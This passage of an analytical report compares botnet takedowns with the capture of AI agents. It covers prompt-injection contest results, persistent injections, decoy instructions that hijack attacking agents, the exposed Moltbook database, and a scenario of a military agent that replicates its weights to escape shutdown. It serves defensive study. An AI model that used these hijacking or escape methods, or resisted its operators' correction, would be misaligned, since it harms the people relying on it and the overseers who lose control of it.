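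The team had only internet addresses to count, so it used the average number per hour, a measure that had proved reliable for Torpig. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but if the missing share stays about the same, this doesn't affect the measured rate at which the botnet shrinks. The team left out India, where internet providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the counts fluctuated for months. It also discarded the 10 percent of weekly values that lay furthest from their neighbours, because the sinkholes had sometimes been offline, once for several weeks.

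The team then fitted a curve to each country's counts. Up to the peak, it used a standard growth curve that flattens as vulnerable machines run out. After the peak, it assumed that the botnet lost a fixed percentage of its bots each week, leaving *He⁻ᵞᵗ* after *t* weeks, where *H* is the number at the peak and *γ* is the decay rate. The curves fitted well in all 62 countries. The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, or a loss of 37 percent a year. At that rate, a botnet loses half its bots in about 18 months and still has nearly a tenth of them after five years. Annual losses ranged from about 23 percent in the slowest countries to over 50 percent in the fastest.

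Conficker shrank slowly even for a botnet with no deliberate clean-up, since people replace old computers anyway. In many countries it declined more slowly than the market share of Windows XP and Vista, the versions most of its bots ran on. Owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than other people to upgrade.

DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports more than 700,000 addresses nearly seven years after Conficker appeared. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier million without knowing the period over which the company counted, but it suggests that the worm was still widespread.

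### Did national campaigns help?

By late 2011, Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes for cleaning infected computers. These programmes typically collected sinkhole data, passed it to internet providers so the providers could warn customers, and offered advice or removal tools. If the programmes worked, Conficker should have declined faster in those countries than elsewhere.

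Asghari and colleagues found no sign that national anti-botnet programmes made Conficker infections decline faster. A statistical test of the difference in decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a comparison with so few countries that had programmes could easily miss a moderate one. Much of Germany's response to Conficker had also taken place before its programme started in 2010.

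Most of the bots were on the networks of consumer internet providers, so the programmes targeted the right networks. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers, which may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the team that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

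There is limited evidence from the Netherlands that internet providers can help remove bots. The share of Dutch Conficker bots on consumer networks fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013, so those networks got rid of Conficker faster than other Dutch networks. The two largest Dutch providers were running their own clean-up programmes at the time, but we can't tell from these figures whether the programmes caused the fall.

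Differences between countries mattered more for how far the worm spread. Technological development and software piracy rates together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infections per vulnerable computer. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing their software, which also prevents them from receiving Microsoft's removal tool.

Leaving a harmless bot in place is risky because the weakness that let it in may also let in other malware. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses that contacted the Gameover Zeus sinkhole also contacted Conficker's. Some of these matches must come from different computers that shared an address or used it at different times, but the overlap was still 6 percent when addresses were compared day by day. Only a small share of all internet users had either infection, so the overlap would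 have been far smaller by chance.

### Mozi's short-lived bots

Conficker declined slowly, mostly on home and office computers. More recent figures come from Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices. In late 2023 an unknown party, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent its bots a file that removed the malware and installed itself instead. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, although many people had described the 2023 operation as a complete takedown.

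Researchers counted Mozi's bots mainly by crawling the bots' peer lists and by setting up internet addresses that accepted any connection and recorded Mozi's attempts to break in. Earlier studies had found daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 bots in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. Mozi may have shrunk by about a quarter since 2022, but the studies used different instruments, so the true change could be larger or smaller.

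Few of the bots of 2025 can have survived from before the removal. Mozi gives each new infection its own identifier, so the team could measure how long infections lasted. The median was 10.4 hours and the mean about two days. To keep the population level, Mozi must have been infecting several thousand devices a day. It needs no operator for this, because every bot scans for vulnerable devices and supplies them with the malware. The newest flaw it used dated from 2022.

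The removal file probably worked on many devices, but it could not stop Mozi from reinfecting them or infecting others. A removal campaign for self-spreading malware has to clean devices faster than the remaining bots infect new ones, and continue until almost no bots are left. Even then, the malware can start spreading again if new vulnerable devices are connected. In September 2025, infections rose sharply in Pakistan, where one internet provider went from four infected addresses to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect that somebody had connected a batch of old devices.

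A small group of bots kept the network connected. Most bots in the network lasted for hours, but 83 stayed active throughout the four months in which the team collected peer lists, and 71 percent of all bots listed at least one of these 83 as a peer at some point. Removing them might do more damage to the network than removing thousands of ordinary bots, although nobody has tested this on Mozi.

It is doubtful whether anyone still controlled the botnet. No new malware versions or orders appeared during the study, and the bots' most common instructions still directed them to report to a registered domain name that led to no working server. Mohammed and colleagues think the operators could revive the botnet. A botnet may therefore be idle because its operators lost control, lost interest or are waiting, and counting its bots from outside can't show which.

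### Domain names that takedowns missed

In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues developed a way to look for domain names that a takedown had overlooked. They used a large North American internet provider's passive DNS data, a historical record of which domain names pointed to which internet addresses.

The team started with the domain names that a takedown had targeted, listed every IP address those names had pointed to during the previous seven days, and then listed all other names that had pointed to the same addresses. An operator can replace a domain name cheaply but often keeps the same server behind it. Because a server may also host innocent websites, the team removed popular sites and looked for names that known malware had contacted or that an automated system rated as suspicious. It also ran samples of the malware while making their usual servers appear unavailable,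 to see what else they would try to contact.

The team applied the method to three operations by Microsoft and compared how often the provider's customers looked up the related names and the targeted names. A ratio of two, for example, means twice as many lookups for the related names:

| Takedown | Names used for comparison | Related names that malware contacted | Related names with a bad reputation |
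|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Those in the court order | 0.91 | 5.69 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | Those in the court order | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| Zeus, March 2012 | Those Microsoft sinkholed | 0.55 | 2.22 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | Those Microsoft sinkholed | 13.82 | 18.96 |

The 3322.org operation missed a large part of its target. To stop the Nitol botnet, Microsoft took over the DNS servers for every name ending in 3322.org. It sinkholed the names it considered malicious and let the others work normally. Nadji and colleagues pointed out that the malicious names it missed then got reliable service from a professional company.

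The other two cases are less clear. Microsoft's action against one Zeus botnet seems to have covered most domain names with a known link to malware. It also sinkholed many more names than the court order listed, apparently including some taken from another group's sinkhole. Suspicious names on the same servers still drew more than twice as many lookups, but they may have belonged to other criminals. The Kelihos operation stopped all lookups of the names in the court order. Its high ratio for suspicious names came partly from a single name that the team could not link to Kelihos with certainty. But Kelihos also had a peer-to-peer backup, which may have helped its operators rebuild it.

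One of the three operations certainly missed names that mattered. The other two may have as well, and one of those two left a second channel open. Three cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and nobody had a complete list of any botnet's names to check the results against.

The team also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. In 25 of them, the related domain names that malware contacted drew more lookups than the names a security company was already tracking. Seizing only the tracked names would probably have left the operators of these botnets with some of their bots. Twenty-five of the 45 had no backup channel, and another 17 had only a fixed list of further names. The team concluded that seizing domain names alone could probably disable these 42, but did not test this by seizing them. *Still Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Perdisci and Antonakakis, 2017) later returned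 to the subject.

### Seizures of attack-for-hire sites

The most careful recent estimates of how seizures affect crime concern booters, websites where customers pay a few dollars to flood a target with traffic. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. A second wave in May 2023 took 13 domain names belonging to 11 booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compared attack numbers before and after each wave in four datasets covering two years. Two datasets came from decoy servers that attackers tried to misuse, one from a company that protects networks, and one from the running totals that booters publish about themselves.

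The first wave cut the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. The second had hardly any effect. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically in under two days. Nine booters lost their domain names in both waves, and after the second they usually had a newly bought one working within an hour.

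Many customers did not follow the sites that returned, where visits were 80 to 90 percent lower than before the seizures. Yet attacks dipped for only six weeks, which is hard to explain unless customers went to other booters or a few heavy users accounted for most of the attacks. The data offer some support for both explanations. A quarter of the addresses that visited a seized site visited more than one, which means many customers knew where else to go.

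The FBI's earlier seizure of 15 booter sites, in December 2018, had much the same result. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, examined five months of traffic around the seizure from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They found that attack traffic fell only temporarily and that one booter quickly reopened under a new name.

Some booters rent or own a botnet, but many booter attacks instead use misconfigured servers that belong to other people. The attacker sends these servers small requests with the victim's address forged as the return address, and they send much larger replies to the victim. Seizing a booter's website cuts off its customers but leaves the botnet or servers behind it untouched. Customers can also read the site's new address in a chat channel, whereas a bot can find a new server only in ways its program allows. The quick return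 of booters is therefore better evidence of how soon criminals can get back to business than of whether an outsider could keep control of their bots.

Customers who ordered through software behaved more like bots. Months after the first wave, one customer's program was still sending a seized site up to about 500 requests a day for attacks on a few targets, although the site's domain now led to a warning page that the researchers ran for the police. Vu and colleagues think the customer was probably a smaller booter reselling the service, and that its operator had not noticed the seizure.

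### What a fall in the numbers can mean

A botnet may appear to change size because the counting method changed. After police sinkholed the Beebone botnet, the number of known infected machines rose to more than 35,000, nearly three times the first estimate, according to eWeek's *Joint International Effort Disrupts Beebone Botnet*. The increase probably came from better detection rather than growth, since a sinkhole detects bots that earlier methods miss. Counting differences can also exaggerate the captors' success, if they compare the botnet's footprint before the takeover with its live population afterwards.

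Even a real fall in the number of victims may have a cause other than the takeover. ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts* reports that the average number of victims per command server fell from 3,763 in January to 338 in March of one year, just after Europol took a botnet called Ramnit offline. Ramnit had infected 3.2 million computers, so its removal is a plausible cause. But the average would also fall if criminals had set up many new servers with few victims each.

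Botnet takeovers seldom have a comparison group, something similar that the police left alone, because most botnets are international and police act against the whole network at once. Vu and colleagues describe a case that does have one. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning British users that attacks for hire were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped increasing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. That comparison rules out most worldwide causes, though not a purely British one. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

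Seasonal changes in attacks can also distort estimates of a seizure's effect. Police often seize booters just before Christmas because attacks increase when more people are playing games. Comparing November with late December would therefore understate the effect, while comparing December with February might overstate it by including the normal decline after the holidays. Two years of data, as in the booter study, help separate the effect of a seizure from the seasonal pattern.

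If researchers count only the old bots, they will record success even when the same criminals continue their crimes with other malware, as Qakbot's alleged leader did. People can therefore agree on the facts of an operation but disagree about whether it succeeded. Nadji and colleagues called the first Kelihos takedown largely a success because the targeted names stopped working. A CircleID commentary (2012) dismissed the claim that Kelihos had been taken down, because the operation hardly affected the criminals or their core infrastructure, and the criminals soon released another version.

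The three measures give quite different results for the same operations:

| Operation | Operator's control | Infected machines | Criminal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Interrupted until operators moved their servers | Still infected | Spam down by two-thirds to three-quarters for months |
| Conficker, 2009 | Mostly lost | Rising for nearly two years, then down 37% a year in the median country | Fake antivirus sales in April 2009, then little |
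| Booters, first wave of 2022 | Just over half back, most within days | Not the target | Attacks down 20–40% for up to six weeks |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Lost | Reportedly clean in tens of thousands of cases | Alleged attacks on companies by other means |
| Mozi, 2023 | No sign of use in 2025 | About 12,500 a day in 2025 | Bots still breaking into devices |

McColo was a hosting company that many spammers used. Its internet providers disconnected it in November 2008, and spam fell at once although no bot had been cleaned or captured, so a fall in crime is weak evidence of capture. Conficker's long survival is equally weak evidence against capture, because the working group held most of the bots throughout but did not remove them. The operator's loss of control is better evidence, but it is harder to observe from outside than the other two.

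### Which takeovers become public

Police and companies seldom announce their failures, so the public record could greatly overstate how often takeovers succeed. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and organisers announce every success but only one in four failures. The success rate in the public record would then be 80 percent.

The actual proportions are unknown, but people in the field have described the same tendency. Antonakakis wrote in *Revisiting Takedowns* that only a handful of operations could be objectively evaluated and judged a success, and that the press had praised short-term gains while specialists dealt with the aftermath. In eWeek's *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, Foster claimed that criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet, and wondered whether marketing departments were running the takedowns. He was hardly neutral, since Damballa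 was a security company. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* reports that companies that had carried out takedowns, including Microsoft, disagreed with him.

Authorities also tend to announce takeovers early. The Justice Department announced the Qakbot operation four days after it began, before anyone could know whether the operators would return. A count of successes based on press releases would have included that operation and the one against Emotet, whose operators were back within ten months.

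The long-term studies have the opposite bias, because researchers can follow a botnet for years only if it survives that long. Conficker and Mozi are therefore probably much more persistent than most botnets.

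## Evidence on the capture of AI agents

There seems to be no public record of a distributed AI agent being taken over as Torpig and Emotet were. Researchers have analyzed how someone might stop such an agent and tested whether outsiders can redirect agents one at a time. An incident in 2026 also exposed the accounts of a great many agents at once. The tests are the most useful evidence because they show that an outsider can redirect an agent without stealing a key, breaking into a server or buying a domain name. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone could redirect thousands of copies at once and keep control of them.

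An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again. The model's weights, a very large file of numbers, hold what it learned in training. Ordinary software around the model passes text to it, carries out the actions and stores notes for later. An outsider could try to change the weights, take over the surrounding software, or put text in front of the model that changes what it does. Botnets had rough counterparts to the first two, since police replaced Emotet's program and the Santa Barbara team answered Torpig's bots. They had no counterpart to the third, because bots could not be persuaded by text.

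### Plans for stopping hostile agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) consider what would happen if a state lost control of an AI agent it had built to attack power, water and fuel systems. They argue that once the agent had copied itself to machines around the world, nobody could stop it by cutting one connection or seizing one computer. It could divide its model into fragments, keep each fragment on several machines and replace any lost copies. Defenders would have to find every fragment, and might never be certain that they had.

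This argument is about destroying the agent, but most botnet takeovers did not depend on finding every bot. Police changed a file on a few Emotet servers, and the bots downloaded it themselves. Dubber and Lazar don't discuss botnet takedowns, but the agent in their example directs its malware through a botnet it built beforehand. Those bots would need a way to find commands and identify which ones to accept, so somebody might capture them like any other bots, even if the model survived elsewhere.

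Dubber and Lazar's answer to one objection also makes capture look easier. The objection is that model weights are so large that copying them everywhere would attract attention. They reply that an agent could install the full model only on suitable machines, such as idle clusters of powerful processors, and leave tiny loader programs on the rest. But if the small programs depended on a few large machines, the network would resemble Emotet's tiers, and an outsider who took over the large machines could probably reach the small programs through them.

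Dubber and Lazar's evidence is a list of existing AI tools that can help with each stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the target network. They ran no experiments and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous weapon of this kind. Two of their suggested countermeasures come close to capture. Defenders could feed the agent corrupted data or commands, or lure it into copying itself to isolated machines where they could study or dismantle it.

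They also concede that an enemy could exploit an agent's mistakes by giving it deceptive input. They think this matters less online than on a battlefield, because network traffic follows fixed formats that leave little to interpret. But a fixed format only helps an agent read a message correctly, and the content can still be false.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) compare hostile agents with botnets. They write that ordinary botnets and worms do the same thing on every machine, so defenders can stop every copy with a single patch or shared signature (a pattern security software uses to recognise malware). Agents that adapt at every step would take that advantage away.

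Their contrast is about recognising an attack. Most captors of botnets relied on a different kind of uniformity, in that every bot used the same rule to determine whose commands to accept. An agent could vary its code and tactics on every machine and still be open to capture if all its copies accepted updates from one server.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues mainly recommend better detection, because defenders can't disrupt computing power or command channels they haven't found. They cite a modest botnet takedown in which Amazon used decoy servers to map a botnet's command servers, then worked with the hosting company to take them offline within 48 hours. This cut off the operator, but apparently nobody else gained control of the bots.

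The evidence about what hostile agents depend on is better. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could observe the wider campaign because it ran on the company's own model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to respond by dividing the work among several providers, or by running openly available models on their own computers, where no provider can watch them or cut them off.

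A few malicious programs already depend on a language model much as Torpig depended on its server. LAMEHUG, which Russian state hackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, got its commands from a language model while it was running. If someone else had sent commands in the model's place, LAMEHUG would presumably have run them too, unless it could check who sent them.

### Redirecting an agent with text

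Many agents have to read text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and code. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, and the agent may follow them as if the user had written them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking. It works because the agent's model receives the user's request and the stranger's text as a single stream of words, and has to infer from the wording and any labels which parts are instructions to follow.

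*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly US AISI), addressed how to measure agent hijacking. Because a model can respond differently to the same text each time, the testers repeated their attacks. This raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent, according to Weights & Biases' summary, *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

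If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, two attempts would have raised the success rate to 82 percent and three to 92 percent. Repeated attempts raised it to only 80 percent, which suggests that some attacks kept failing while others worked almost every time. This matters for capture because an attacker who finds a reliable attack can reuse it.

Later tests let members of the public write the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' report on one such competition, gives attack success rates consistently close to 100 percent across different models and situations.

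The results of a later competition look far better for the agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), by a large team led by the security company Gray Swan, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the participants tried to manipulate them without the user noticing. The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2 percent of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

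The difference between nearly 100 percent and 3 percent probably owes more to the method of counting than to better models. A rate per attempt is low when most attempts are bad guesses, but an attacker needs only one that works. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would rise quickly:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
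| 0.5% (most resistant model) | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 3.2% (all attempts together) | 28% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (least resistant model) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last column is close to the conditions of the contest. If every model faced every scenario, participants made about 510 attempts at each pairing of model and scenario. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some scenarios may resist every attack. Even so, the same agents could easily look almost safe by one measure and almost defenceless by the other.

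However, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so developers can evidently make hijacking much harder. An attacker who gets only a few tries before someone notices would have a poor chance against the strongest model.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of these contests in April, June, July and August 2026. Gray Swan also set up a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. Participants try to cause irreversible harm, for example by making an agent leak private data, destroy files or send money.

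CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls red-teaming competitions a unique way to assess AI systems under pressure from opponents. These competitions are less informative about capture, because an agent that sends one unwanted payment has obeyed an outsider only once, whereas police controlled Emotet's bots for 89 days.

### From one agent to many copies

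A success rate per attempt does not show what share of an agent's copies an attacker could redirect. Suppose 10,000 copies of the same agent all read one web page, and attacks on that agent succeed 0.5 percent of the time. Any hostile text on the page might redirect about 50 copies, or one text in 200 might redirect all 10,000 and the rest none.

The second possibility is much closer to capture, because the attacker could test many texts on his own copy of the agent and publish only the one that works. Botnet captors similarly took apart a sample of the malware in a laboratory before they approached the live network. CAISI's repeated attacks suggest that the truth lies between the two possibilities, since some attacks seem to have been far more reliable than others.

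Using different models would not necessarily solve the problem. Gray Swan's team found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. They think this points to a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. But a strategy usually needs some adaptation for each target, so this is weaker evidence than a single text that could redirect every model without being changed.

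Keeping control of an agent may be harder than gaining it. When a task ends, the agent may discard the text that redirected it, much as a restarted router lost the FBI's changes. The attacker needs the text to survive in the agent's stored notes, or needs the agent to keep returning to a page the attacker controls. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research on persistent injections and think attackers could eventually commandeer other people's agents in this way. They also mention the 2025 s1ngularity attack, in which attackers hijacked their victims' own agents and used them to extract data.

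Defenders can use the same weakness. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe decoy computers that contain hidden instructions for any hostile agent that breaks in. Two research teams (Ayzenshteyn and colleagues; Heckel and Weller) have shown that such instructions can make an attacking agent download and run the defender's code. This could give the defender access to the computer the attack came from.

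These experiments are the closest thing to a takeover of a hostile agent, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues caution that more sophisticated agents may not fall for the trick. The defender also has to guess where an unknown agent will look, and may get only one chance. A defender who knows that the agent uses an openly available model can download the model and practise on it first.

### Moltbook's exposed database

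Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and message one another. In early 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read its database. The site used a key that is safe to publish as long as rules limit which records each visitor can see. Wiz's Gal Nagli explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* that Moltbook lacked those rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

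The database held a login token for each of the roughly 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* states that an attacker with these tokens could "fully impersonate any agent on the platform", including by posting and sending messages in its name.

Someone with an agent's token could have impersonated it on Moltbook but not captured it, because the agent's own model and software would have gone on following its owner's instructions. This was like being able to send false reports in the name of every Torpig bot without being able to give any of them orders.

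According to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*, Wiz's researchers could also edit existing posts and insert malicious content, even after a first attempt to fix the problem. An attacker could have used this to show the same hostile text to every agent that visited a popular post. Injections work well in contests, so some agents would probably have followed it.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the exposed data before Moltbook fixed the vulnerability. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a post written with a stolen token looks like any other post by that agent.

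The figure of 1.5 million also overstates how many active agents were at risk. It counts registrations, so it is at best a footprint. Neowin reported just over 35,000 email addresses of human owners, or about 43 registered agents per address. Many registrations may have belonged to agents that posted once or never. Some private messages also contained keys to the human owners' OpenAI accounts, which would have let an outsider use those accounts but not steer the agents.

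### Bots and AI agents compared

The table marks a point "shown" if a test or incident demonstrates it, "argued" if it rests on reasoning, and "unknown" if neither settles it.

| Question | Bots | AI agents | Status for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can update them? | Whoever controls the update server and any signing key | Whoever controls the weights, the surrounding software or the stored notes | Argued |
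| How do they verify orders? | Some check a signature, others accept any reply in the right format | The software can check a sender, but the model may still obey text from strangers | Shown |
| What do copies share? | Program, addresses or naming rule, keys | Weights, often a provider, sometimes a store of credentials | Shown for credentials and for some weaknesses, argued for the rest |
| Can they notice a new controller? | Only if a check built into the program fails | Perhaps, if the new orders don't fit the old ones | Unknown |
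| Can an outsider persuade them? | No | Perhaps, by giving reasons to change sides | Unknown |

Updates work differently depending on where the model runs. If a company hosts a model that many agents connect to, it can change the behaviour of all of them by replacing the model, and so could an intruder with the same access. This would resemble the intrusion into Totolink's update server, which gave Aisuru's operators control of many routers at once. If each copy runs on its own machine with its own weights, there may be no such central point, but the copies are also harder for the operator to repair.

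Verification is the biggest difference between bots and AI agents. A bot that checks signatures gives the same result every time and never has to interpret a stranger's prose. Agent developers have tried to make models rank instructions by their source. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) lists an "instruction hierarchy" among the newer safeguards. Under such a hierarchy, the model should put its developer's and user's instructions ahead of anything it reads while working. The model follows this order only as a learned tendency, which sometimes fails.

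The agent's software can still check signatures before it passes orders to the model. That would stop an outsider from posing as the operator, but it wouldn't help with a hostile web page, because the operator has told the agent to read web pages. The same government notice also lists the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This wouldn't prevent a hijacking, but it would limit what the hijacker gained.

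Proving an agent's identity has a similar limit. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agents that deal with critical infrastructure to carry credentials that others can check cryptographically. These would help investigators trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. But a hijacked agent would still carry its genuine credentials, so a website that checked them would let it in.

The contests measured whether an agent did something harmful, so it is hard to judge from them whether agents would notice a new controller. Unlike Torpig's bots, an agent could in principle compare a new order with earlier ones, find it suspicious and ask its operator for confirmation.

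Even human experts are not very good at noticing deception. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a study in which 130 professional security testers attacked a network that contained decoys. They aimed 52 percent of their commands at the decoys, and only one of about 60 participants correctly identified any decoy as fake. People who had merely heard that there might be deception worked more slowly. Suspicion could similarly make an AI agent safer but less useful.

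A successful injection usually makes the model treat a stranger's text as an order, whereas persuasion could work even if the model correctly identifies the speaker, for example by convincing it that its operator has lost the right to give orders. A signature check would protect less against persuasion the more freedom an agent has to act on its own judgement. Some of the 8,648 successful attacks of 2026 may have relied on persuasion, but we can't tell how many from the total.

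### Could capable agents defend themselves?

One objection is that the botnet record is a poor guide because bots are simple programs and their developers made careless mistakes. A capable agent could accept only signed orders, keep several channels to its operator and compare its behaviour with that of other copies. It could also find and fix its own weaknesses before anyone exploited them. Torpig's operators took ten days to respond to the takeover of their botnet, but an agent might need only minutes. Dubber and Lazar's self-repairing network would be an extreme case.

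Part of this reply is convincing. Signatures stopped many people who took over botnets from giving the bots orders, and a competent agent would have little reason not to use them. The seventeenfold difference between models in the 2026 contest also shows that agents can get much better at resisting text from strangers.

Self-repair is less convincing, because an agent must first detect that something is wrong. It could compare its program and weights with a signed record and replace anything that had changed, but a hijacking through text changes neither. An agent hijacked this way would pass the check unless it also examined its notes and recent behaviour.

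Asking other copies of an agent for a second opinion helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose a hostile text has a 5 percent chance of fooling any one copy, and three copies vote on every decision. If their errors are independent, the text fools at least two copies only 0.7 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the chance remains 5 percent however many copies vote. Real copies probably fall between these cases, because they can respond differently to the same text but share the same underlying weaknesses.

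An operator could reduce this risk by mixing different models, though the strategies that worked across model families in 2026 would limit the benefit. Votes would also need protection against false voters. An outsider who could add his own copies to the network might outvote the real ones, much as Calvet and colleagues used a few machines to pose as many of Waledac's peers. The agents would then need signed proof of membership, and attackers might try to steal the issuer's signing key.

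The operator's ability to intervene creates a similar problem. If agents accept a signed order to stop or change course, anyone who steals the signing key can give that order, as the FBI apparently could with Qakbot through the botnet's relays. If agents accept no such order, the operator has no key to lose but can't correct agents that go wrong, and an outsider could still try to redirect them through the text they read.
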